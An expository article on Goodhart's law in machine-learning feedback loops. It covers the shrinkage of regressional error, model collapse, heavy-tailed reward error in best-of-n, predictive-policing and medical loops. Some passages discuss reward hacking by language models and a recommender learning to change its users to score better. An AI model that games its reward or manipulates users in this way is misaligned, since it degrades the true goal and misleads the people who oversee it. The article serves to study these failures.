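# Regressional, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in feedback loops: from drift to exploitation

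## Feedback loops, proxies and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976, in the papers of a Sydney conference, and its bibliography marks it as the first reference to the law. Others have since applied the idea to school tests, hospital targets and machine learning. When a machine learning system learns from data that its own outputs have changed, the measure comes under pressure again at every round of training.

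### A site that ranks answers

For example, a question-and-answer site might use a model to predict how likely readers are to approve of each answer to a question by up-voting it. The site lists the answers in order of predicted approval. Readers start at the top and vote. Every night the engineers add the day's votes to the dataset and retrain the model.

The true goal, V, is what the designer wants but usually cannot measure. Here, it is that readers find correct and useful answers. The proxy, U, is the quantity that stands in for V, which on this site is approval. The deployed model is the ranker. The people affected are the readers, and also the authors, who can see which answers do well. The data collected are the votes. The evaluator is the person, model or program that gives the score. Here, the voters fill that role; in other systems it is a reward model, a second learned model that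 predicts human judgements. Engineers then retrain the ranker on the votes. This is a feedback loop because the system's outputs change the data that engineers later use to train or score it.

Retraining is only one of the places where a loop can close. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divided automated decision systems into components and identified five that a decision can feed back into. On the answer site, the ranking can change:

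- who keeps using the site;
- what readers actually like;
- the recorded features that describe a reader, such as past clicks;
- the vote that a reader gives to an answer;
- which answers collect votes at all, and so enter the training set.

If the new votes did not depend on the ranking at all, the site would just be accumulating data, and retraining on it every night would not create a feedback loop.

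The effects of a feedback loop depend on which part of the system it feeds back into. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in the recommended item than the other. Users who got no recommendation left the platform, and new users joined from each group in proportion to its current share. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and new clicks gradually removed the error, so a feedback loop can also correct a proxy.

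Real answer sites are similar enough to make this example useful. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017), in *The myopia of crowds*, analysed votes from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. By default, Stack Exchange sorts answers by vote totals rather than by a prediction, but votes still set the order and the order still affects the votes. An answer's position in the list and the screen space it took up were strongly associated with voters' choices. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance only adds a mark of the asker's opinion. These cues mattered more as the number of answers grew. The data are observational and better answers presumably do tend to sit higher, so the regressions cannot show exactly how much of a vote comes from position, but they do make it hard to treat votes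 as a clean measure of quality.

### The four effects

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relationship to the goal, expanding a list Garrabrant drew up in 2017. In the paper's basic setting, a regulator cannot see the goal, V, so it keeps only those states of the world in which the proxy, U, passes a threshold c.

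The *regressional effect* is that selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. In the simplest model, U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is random noise. For example, the answer with the most votes out of fifty is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in which readers saw it, so on average it is less good than its votes suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, though some writers doubt that it should be called a Goodhart effect.

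The *extremal effect* occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy and goal agree. The model of their relationship may be a simplification that works only in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The relationship itself may also change past a boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. On the answer site, suppose longer answers are usually more useful and get more votes. A ranker that learned this from answers of 100 to 800 words may put a 10,000-word answer first, even though hardly anyone can use it.

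The *causal effect* is that acting on the system changes the proxy without a matching change in the true goal. If the site pins an answer to the top of the page, the answer gets more votes but is no more correct. The site might cause this effect by setting the proxy directly, as by adding votes; by changing something that lies between goal and proxy, such as how many people read the answer; or by acting on a shared cause of both. Suppose that an author's experience makes answers both more correct and more popular, and the site therefore admits only very experienced authors. Answers may well improve, but the remaining differences in votes now come mostly from other things, so further selection on votes achieves less than the old correlation would lead us to expect.

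The *adversarial effect* occurs when an agent with a different goal makes the proxy serve that goal. For example, an author who sells software learns which answers the ranker favours, then writes answers that collect votes and recommend the product. Manheim and Garrabrant also use the story, possibly a legend, of the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The adversarial effect differs in kind from the other three because the agent has to work through one of them, by exploiting noise, pushing cases to extremes or interfering with causes. People disagree about how much a trained model must have in common with the software seller for the effect to count as adversarial.

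### Selecting and intervening

Which effects are possible depends on whether one chooses among existing cases or changes them. Suppose fifty answers have already collected votes from readers who saw them in random order. Picking the answer with the most votes changes neither the votes nor the usefulness of any answer. The relevant quantity is E[V | U ≥ c], the average usefulness of answers with at least c votes. If votes carry any information about usefulness, this average will normally be higher than the average for all answers.

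Now suppose an engineer takes an arbitrary answer and sets its vote count to c. The answer's expected usefulness is then E[V | do(U = c)], where "do" is the standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable instead of observing it. Although votes correlate with usefulness, they do not cause it, so this equals E[V], the average over all answers, however large c is.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. The causal effect requires intervention, so it disappears if the site only samples answers that already have high votes. It can occur even if nobody was mistaken about the world beforehand. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses an accurate model of wind speed to place windmills, but enough windmills slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

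A ranker selects and intervenes in one step. Choosing which of the existing answers goes first is selection, and displaying it first is an intervention on the votes that come next. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and half of all readers would approve of each. Ten readers see each answer, and by luck A gets 6 votes and B gets 4, so the site puts A first. Of the next 100 readers, 80 read only A and 20 read only B, and half of each group approve. A now has 46 votes and B has 14. A came first by luck, which is the regressional effect, and its position then widened its lead from 3:2 to more than 3:1, which is the causal effect.

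In this toy case, the site can easily fix the problem by dividing votes by readers, which gives 51% for A and 47% for B, close to the truth. This works only if position affects how many people read an answer but not what they think of it.

There is good experimental evidence that visible ratings change judgement. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) report a randomized experiment on a social news site. According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A positive manipulation made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct negative manipulations, so the bias was mostly upwards. The experimenters raised U without changing the comments, and U then rose further. Because they chose which comments to boost at random, differences in quality cannot explain the further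 rise.

Selection versus intervention is related to, and easily confused with, the distinction in Demski's *Selection vs Control*. Demski separates processes that can try many options and get feedback on each, such as a search over network weights, from processes that must steer along a single path, such as a guided missile. That distinction is about how an optimizer works, while selection versus intervention is about whether the act changes the cases. The two distinctions often coincide, since a controller acts on the world at every step, but not always. Natural selection, for example, is a selection process in Demski's sense, yet it changes the world in which it goes on selecting.

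### Two kinds of learner

So far the ranker has only predicted. Each night the engineers fit it to stored votes, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match those votes as closely as possible. Because the votes are fixed during fitting, the procedure does not reward a change to the ranker for making tomorrow's readers easier to predict or more generous. A feedback loop around such a model is a predictive loop, or blind loop. It can still change its readers a great deal. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the recommender that lost most of one group of users was an ordinary logistic regression, refitted after each round.

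*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this property a strict design rule. The predictor may forecast the consequences of its own published answers, but its training must depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on what those answers bring about. This rule prevents training from rewarding the predictor for influencing the world. Its outputs can still affect future training data, however, because observations made after deployment may enter a larger dataset for a later training run.

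An optimizing policy is a system that training or search changes towards whatever raises its score. Suppose the site replaces its ranker with a language model that writes the answers, and trains that model to get approval. Training now makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason they score well. Optimization pressure is how strongly it does this. The failure that can follow is usually called *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as optimization systematically shifting a model towards outputs that maximize the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Early in training, the proxy reward and the true objective usually improve together, which makes the later divergence easy to miss.

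The two kinds of learner are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on the whole training procedure, not just on the model or its loss function. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In their small test problems, ordinary gradient descent did not lead to the second strategy. They then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. This could produce high rates of the unwanted behaviour, even though the performance measure was the same. In a simulated news recommender, built so that users' interests would drift somewhat anyway, the outer loop made the drift earlier, faster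 and larger.

This matters for ordinary engineering. If the answer site trains ten rankers, runs each for a month and keeps the one whose predictions were most accurate, each ranker is a predictor, but the selection process rewards influence on readers. Bengio and colleagues exclude this by forbidding developers to choose between saved versions of a model based on the error they measure after deployment.

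### The stage claim

The stage claim ties the four effects to these two kinds of learner. It treats drift in a predictive loop and exploitation by an optimizing policy as successive conditions, each with its own typical effects. It has three premises:

1. Predictive loops diverge from the true goal mainly through regressional and causal effects.
2. Optimizing policies add pressure that finds the evaluator's errors, and this brings in adversarial effects.
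3. An observer can tell which of the two conditions holds.

Either premise can fail without the other. The first is a claim about proportions, and it needs a qualification because the software seller can game a ranker that only predicts. Pagan and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial feedback loop" for roughly this situation, in which people respond strategically to a system's decisions. The adversary in such a loop is one of the people affected, and the model need not be an optimizing policy. The second premise combines a fairly plain mechanism, that errors get found under pressure, with a contestable name for it, so someone could accept the mechanism and reject the name.

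The third premise is probably the most demanding. Sinan Aral, one of the experimenters on the news site, told MIT News that in most circumstances it is hard to tell high quality from the influence of earlier ratings, which is why the team had to randomize. Anyone who has only the logs of a running system faces the same difficulty. They also cannot conclude from an absence of exploitation that the loop is blind, because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a learner that does not exploit an opportunity may have no incentive to do so, or may be too weak, too briefly trained or unlucky.

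The closest published idea to the stage claim is a remark by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. They suggest that, roughly, the effects begin to appear in order as optimization power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The stage claim instead orders the effects by kind of learner, so the two schemes could easily rank a weak optimizing policy and a predictor inside a very selective system in opposite orders.

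Their list also includes the extremal effect, which the stage claim leaves out. The claim assigns regressional and causal effects to predictive loops and adversarial effects to optimizing policies. If we assign the extremal effect to optimizing policies too, then some of what the second premise describes as finding the evaluator's errors is just leaving the range in which the evaluator was reliable, which requires no adversary. But the extremal effect needs only selection, and predictive systems select too. A site that picks the best of ten human answers will seldom encounter it. If the same site, with the same ranker and the same nightly retraining, picks the best of a million machine-written candidates, it may well encounter the effect on the first day.

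## Selecting on error: the regressional effect in a loop

When usefulness and the noise in the votes are both normally distributed, their variances determine how much of a top answer's lead is luck.

### Why the winner scores too high

Take the simple model U = V + X again, with V and X independent and normal. We want to find the average V among items that score u.

1. Look for a number k such that the remainder V − kU is uncorrelated with U. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V and U is simply Var(V). So Var(V) − k·Var(U) must be zero, which gives k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).
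2. V and U are jointly normal, so a remainder that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of it. Learning u therefore leaves the remainder's average at E[V] − k·E[U].
3. Adding ku back gives the shrinkage formula:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end, k, is the share of an item's lead over the average that we should expect to be real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula and shows that it also holds approximately when V is normal and the error stays within narrow bounds.

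Suppose both variances are 1 and both means are 0, so k is one half. The highest-scoring of 1,000 items then has a U of about 4.6 and a V of about 2.3.

| Number of items | Winner's U | Winner's V | V of the truly best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows with the number of items, but so does the top scorer's V. When only U is known, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its expected V is about half its U.

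### What the next round does to the error

Suppose the site shows the winner to a new group of readers and scores it again. If the new score replaces the old one, it will average 2.3 and the overestimate disappears. This requires that V has not changed and that the new error averages zero and is independent of the old one. If the site averages the scores instead, the overestimate shrinks gradually, to 2.3 divided by the number of scores, or about 0.23 after ten.

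The independence requirement is easy to violate. Suppose half of the error variance comes from a confident tone that readers reward every time. A second score then averages about 3.4, and more votes will not bring it down to 2.3.

The site might instead never score the winner again and store the 4.6 as a training label. A model flexible enough to reproduce individual labels will then predict 4.6 for that answer tomorrow and put it first again. Refitting won't change the prediction, because it already matches the label. The error persists this way only if the model can tell this answer apart from others and no new measurement overrides the label. A model that pools many similar answers does better, because high and low errors cancel. But if the site records scores only for winners, the labels are too high on average, and collecting more of them doesn't correct this.

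The error does not grow in either case. The stored label is 2.3 too high on the first night and still 2.3 too high on the hundredth. The gap widens only if something adds to it, as the causal effect does when the top position attracts further votes. This matters for the first premise of the stage claim, that the drift of predictive loops is partly due to the regressional effect. That effect alone gives a loop a constant error, which only some other mechanism can turn into drift.

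Fresh data does not remove the regressional effect if selection then resumes. Gao and colleagues considered developers who repeatedly collect new human judgements, refit the reward model and optimize against it again. Under their simplifying assumptions, this reduces other kinds of failure but leaves the regressional effect unchanged. This makes sense because each new reward model has its own errors, which the next round of optimization can select.

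### Drift without selection

A loop can also drift from the truth without any selection. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 data points, draw 100 new points from it, fit again to only the new points, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance divides by n, the number of points, whereas an unbiased estimate would divide by n − 1. On average, each fit therefore keeps (n − 1)/n of the variance, which here is 99%. After 100 rounds, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

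Correcting the estimate does not prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed the variance estimate that divides by n − 1. The expected variance then stays at its original value, but the variance in each run still goes to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. They found that rare words are lost in a similar way. A word that occurs 5 times in the original data may have as little as about a 5% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while one that occurs 500 times has at least a 99% chance.

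Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only for effects that come from optimization. This drift is not one, because every sample goes into the next fit and none is selected for its score. The collapse also happens with the corrected estimate, which does not maximize the likelihood, so maximum likelihood is not the cause even if it counts as optimization. The collapse happens because each round fits the last round's sampling noise as if it were part of the true distribution.

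Researchers call this *model collapse* when it happens to generative models trained on their own output. It depends heavily on discarding old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed for linear regression that the error stays bounded if each model trains on all the data so far. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) extended this to a normal distribution whose new data are an indistinguishable mix of real and generated samples. If the first batch has 100 real points and later rounds keep all earlier data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if all later data are generated.

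They also found the exact condition for the estimates to converge to the truth. The real share of each new batch, multiplied by the batch's weight in the accumulated data, must sum to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed real share satisfies this, however small, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough. But convergence can be very slow once more than half of each batch is generated. Their experiments with an image generator trained repeatedly on small pictures broadly matched the theory.

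Selection enters such a loop when developers filter the generated data. Passing the filter then serves as a proxy, and its error becomes the model's error. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a verifier that keeps only the samples between two limits, and the next mean is the average of those samples. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the verifier accepts everything from −1 to 3. The first filtered round moves the mean from 0 to about 0.28 on average, and later rounds pull it towards 1, the middle of the accepted range.

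### When more selection stops helping

People usually call the regressional effect benign because the item with the highest proxy is still the best choice in expectation. This holds with independent normal error, since k is positive at every score. It can fail when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose a newspaper links to one answer in every 10,000, regardless of quality, and sends it anything from a few hundred to a few million readers who vote. If the site picks the answer with the most votes out of ten, the links will rarely matter, but if it picks from a million, the winner will almost certainly be the one the newspaper sent the most readers, and its usefulness will be about average.

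Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They assume that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is heavy-tailed in the slightly stronger sense that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them nearly always accounts for most of the total. If V's tail is also thinner than X's by a factor of more than t, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as the threshold t rises, so in the limit selection no longer raises the average V. They also proved that if the error's tail falls off faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, harder selection raises the expected V without bound.

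El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens along the way. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, they found that:

- with exponential error, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which more selection does neither good nor harm;
- with power-law error, it rises, peaks and then falls back to the unselected average, so beyond the peak more selection does harm.

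If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes almost perfect among the top items. If the error has the heavier tail, proxy and goal become negatively correlated there.

The harm can start even with mild selection. For a bounded goal and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the items, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that means selecting at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The point at which harm starts depends a lot on the goal, however. In their example with two power laws, harm started only when selection reached about one item in four million.

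The labels for these outcomes have changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reserves "strong" for cases in which selection drives the goal to its minimum, and uses "weak" when the goal merely stays short of its maximum. A rise followed by a return to the average is therefore strong in the older paper and weak in the newer one. The newer paper also adds a *benign* outcome, in which the correlation among selected items fades to zero while the goal still goes to its maximum, as happens with independent normal error.

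All of these tail results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and real errors probably aren't. Without independence, selection can give worse results, even with normal error. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V and has light tails, but nearly all the highest scores come from the middle band, so the expected V returns to 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of V, but worse items have heavier error tails, so selection makes the goal infinitely bad.

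*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats a simpler case of dependence. A model generates n answers to a problem and a scorer picks one, a procedure called best-of-n. Scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and scores of wrong answers are normal with μw and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

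n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* falls to about 7.

The effect of heavy-tailed error also depends on how selection works. Much of Kwa and colleagues' work concerns training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original one. With heavy-tailed error, a model can reach a very high average proxy score with almost no penalty by very rarely producing an output with an extremely high score. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n avoids this failure if the tails satisfy a fairly mild condition, because the expected top score then grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how fast the proxy score grows, but V can still return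 to its average.

The evidence on whether real errors behave this way is mixed. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Scores from one of the models, Starling 7B, were approximately normal on ordinary model-written text. They took this as a sign of light-tailed error, but warned that the error is probably not independent of quality.

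*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) instead compared scores with actual correctness, using 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. In one of these, picking the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by about 0.17 compared with picking at random. The spread of the scores alone was a poor predictor of which combinations would fail. I therefore put limited weight on the earlier finding of normal-looking scores, since it doesn't show whether the highest-scored answers are good.

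### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect does not belong in the taxonomy. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person is seldom the best player. According to the post, this shows only that we cannot perfectly optimize what we cannot perfectly measure, which is obvious without Goodhart's law. Height remains a good measure as long as seven-foot players are better on average than six-foot ones. It was imperfect before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The post would reserve the term “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond this irreducible error.

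Manheim replied in a comment that his work since the original list either concedes or addresses many of these points. He cited his paper with Garrabrant, which connects the regressional effect more clearly to how two correlated quantities diverge at their extremes, and later posts on the difference between regressional and extremal effects. This partly answers the objection, because the post that raised it allows that the effect might deserve the name if highly correlated measures diverge more than people naively expect.

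With normal error, the dispute depends on which relationship is supposed to collapse. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between U and V falls from 0.71 over all items to 0.30 among the top 1%, but an extra point of U still predicts an extra half point of V at every score. The correlation falls only because the selected items differ less in U, and the post explicitly excludes that kind of fall. So for normal error the objection seems right to me in substance, whatever one decides about the name. It does not apply to heavy-tailed error, where a higher score eventually stops predicting a higher V. That is a collapse by any definition, and independent noise is enough to produce it.

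### Shrinking and measuring twice

The simplest remedy is to apply the shrinkage formula and report 2.3 where the raw score is 4.6. This requires an estimate of k, which the site can get by scoring a random sample of answers twice. If the two errors are independent, the covariance between the two scores is Var(V), and dividing it by the variance of a single score gives k.

When every item has the same error variance, shrinking corrects the estimates but leaves their order unchanged. When some scores are noisier than others, it also improves the choice. Suppose 9 of 10 readers approve of one answer and 850 of 1,000 approve of another, on a site where the average approval is 50% and answers vary enough that this average should count as much as 20 readers' votes. Adding 20 imaginary readers, half of whom approve, lowers the first answer's rate from 90% to 63% and the second's from 85% to 84%,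 so the second answer now ranks first.

A second measure with independent error lets the site choose with one score and estimate with the other, much as machine learning engineers keep test data apart from training data. The site doesn't need to know either variance, but it can't use the second score to choose, even among finalists, because that would select on the second score's error too. A second measure is especially useful when errors have heavy tails, because an extreme error in one score is unlikely to recur in the other.

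Gui and colleagues used true correctness as the second measure. On half of the questions, they checked whether the top-scored answers were worse than average and, if so, chose a lower limit on how many candidates to compare. They then tested that limit on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the lower limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. Where they found no failure, they kept the limit at 32, the size of the pool, because a test on 32 candidates cannot rule out that the top-scored answers among thousands would be bad.

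## Acting on predictions: the causal effect in deployed systems

When the error in a feedback loop grows, the most likely cause is that people act on the predictions. Police send patrols and doctors withhold treatments based on them, and the next model learns from data that these decisions have changed.

### Three places to intervene

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Setting a variable directly deletes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. All three causal cases that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish can occur in a system whose model only makes predictions.

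Acting on a prediction can make the proxy less accurate when the proxy and the goal share a cause. Suppose a school uses a practice test to predict final exam results, and gives students with poor predictions lessons in exam technique. If each score is the sum of technique and independent luck, with equal variances, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the lessons cut the variance in technique to a quarter of its original value, the correlation falls to 0.2. Exam results may well have improved, but the practice test now predicts less accurately who needs help next.

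Police use recorded crime as a proxy for how much crime a district has. Discovery is an intermediate variable between the goal and the proxy (crime → discovery → recorded crime), since crime enters the record only if someone notices it. Moving a patrol changes how much crime police discover, so the record changes even if crime does not.

Acting on a prediction can change the proxy itself. Pagan and colleagues consider a lender whose approval alone raises an applicant's credit score. The lender may later read the higher score as a better ability to repay, although the borrower's finances have not changed and nobody has cheated.

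If the school used practice scores only to select students, there would be no causal Goodhart effect, even if it wrongly believed that the scores cause exam results.

### Patrols and crime records

An urn of coloured balls is a simple model of the policing loop. Suppose districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, 6 for A and 4 for B, perhaps because police happened to patrol A more last year. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only patrol to that ball's district. The patrol finds one crime wherever it goes, and in the evening the police add a ball for that district. One possible run begins like this:

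| Day | Chance that the patrol goes to A | Where it goes | Record afterwards (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | 7–4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | 8–4 |
| 3 | 67% | B | 8–5 |
| 4 | 62% | A | 9–5 |
| 5 | 64% | A | 10–5 |

After five days, A has two thirds of the recorded crime. In other runs A's share falls, and the average over all runs stays at 60%. After the first day, for example, A's share is 7/11 with probability 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.6. So on average this loop neither amplifies nor corrects the original imbalance, however much data the police collect.

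A's share of the patrols eventually settles at a level that varies from run to run, and these final shares follow a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. A ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols in about one run in six, and B ends up with more than half in about one in four.

A stricter allocation rule does amplify the imbalance. If the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime, A gets every patrol, and the record reaches 16–4 after ten days and 106–4 after a hundred. Software that flags only the few places with the highest predicted crime is closer to this rule than to the urn.

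Now suppose that crime differs, and a patrol finds a crime on 60% of days in A and 30% of days in B. If patrols should match crime, A should get two thirds of them. Let p be A's share of the n balls, and λA and λB the daily chances of finding a crime. The average daily change in p is then roughly

p(1 − p)(λA − λB) / n

This is positive whenever A has more crime and p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the share keeps rising past two thirds. In the limit, A gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime.

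But the system can approach this limit very slowly. With five balls each at the start and no random variation, A reaches 90% of the record after about 450 recorded crimes if it has twice as much crime as B, but only after about 3 million if it has 20% more. So the limit is a poor guide to what a police department would see within a few years.

The standard correction is to discard some of the finds. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the police add a ball for A only with probability 1 − p, which is B's current share. When a patrol finds a crime in B, they add a ball for B with probability p. A then gains a ball with daily probability p · λA · (1 − p), and B with (1 − p) · λB · p. Both probabilities contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, and the urn settles at that ratio. In the first example, with equal crime and a record of 6–4, the next ball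 is equally likely to go to either district, and 100 new balls bring the average record to 56–54.

This method wastes data, because the police discard 52% of their finds when the record is 6–4 and 82% when it is 9–1. Dividing each district's finds by its number of patrols would keep them all, though the estimate for a rarely visited district would be noisy. Both methods assume that patrols change only what police record, not how much crime people commit.

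Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they are recorded without a patrol. Suppose residents of each district report crimes at the same daily rate as a patrol there would find them. In the example where A has twice as much crime, A's share then settles at √3 − 1, or about 73%. That is much better than 100%, but still above the correct 67%.

There is good evidence that changes in enforcement can greatly change arrest records. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on predictive algorithms, reports that after New York's police changed their strategy on public marijuana possession, arrests rose about twentyfold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. It is hard to believe that public marijuana use rose as much. Arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57.

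### The Oakland simulation

In 2016 Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum tested a crime-forecasting algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts, had published the algorithm after adapting it from models of earthquake aftershocks. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and predicts a crime rate for each. The rate is a background level plus a contribution from every recent recorded crime, and each contribution fades exponentially with time.

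Lum and Isaac used records of drug crimes because health surveys offer a separate measure of drug use. They combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population of Oakland to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. Isaac reports that estimated drug use was spread across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm's targets closely followed the records. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

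This part of the study shows that the algorithm reproduced an existing pattern, which can happen without a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance each day that police would discover additional crime in a targeted square. The algorithm's predicted odds of crime in targeted squares, relative to other squares, then rose significantly above those in the original run. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation supports the direction of the feedback but can't be used to estimate its size in a real police department.

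Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum's employer at the time, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. More importantly, it replied that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since even representative records become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols that find extra crime. The urn model supports this second reply, because a record that starts out correct, with 5 balls for each of two equal districts, still drifts away from an equal split.

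The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions from actual use. PredPol's founders later said, using data from Los Angeles, that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or police analysts chose the locations. This comparison is relevant to whether the software is worse than the analysts, but it is weak evidence against a feedback loop, because the analysts presumably worked from much the same records.

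### Predictions that change treatment

A patrol may change only the record of crime and not the amount, but a medical prediction can change the outcome itself. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss coma patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason. The death counts as a correct prediction, whether or not the patient could have recovered.

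*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a self-fulfilling prediction *transformative* if it changes the outcome, and *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a prediction that contributes to a patient's death is operative if the patient would have died anyway. The record shows the same prediction and death in both cases, so more records of this kind will not help a model distinguish them.

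The loop can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may fall. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital may not notice, because none of them receive it.

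*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a model's accuracy after deployment may not reveal such harm. The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

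Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients predicted to live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

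Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours but raises survival with fast ones from 20% to 40%:

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After, only slow tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises. The AUC depends on how well tumour growth separates survivors from the rest, and the policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

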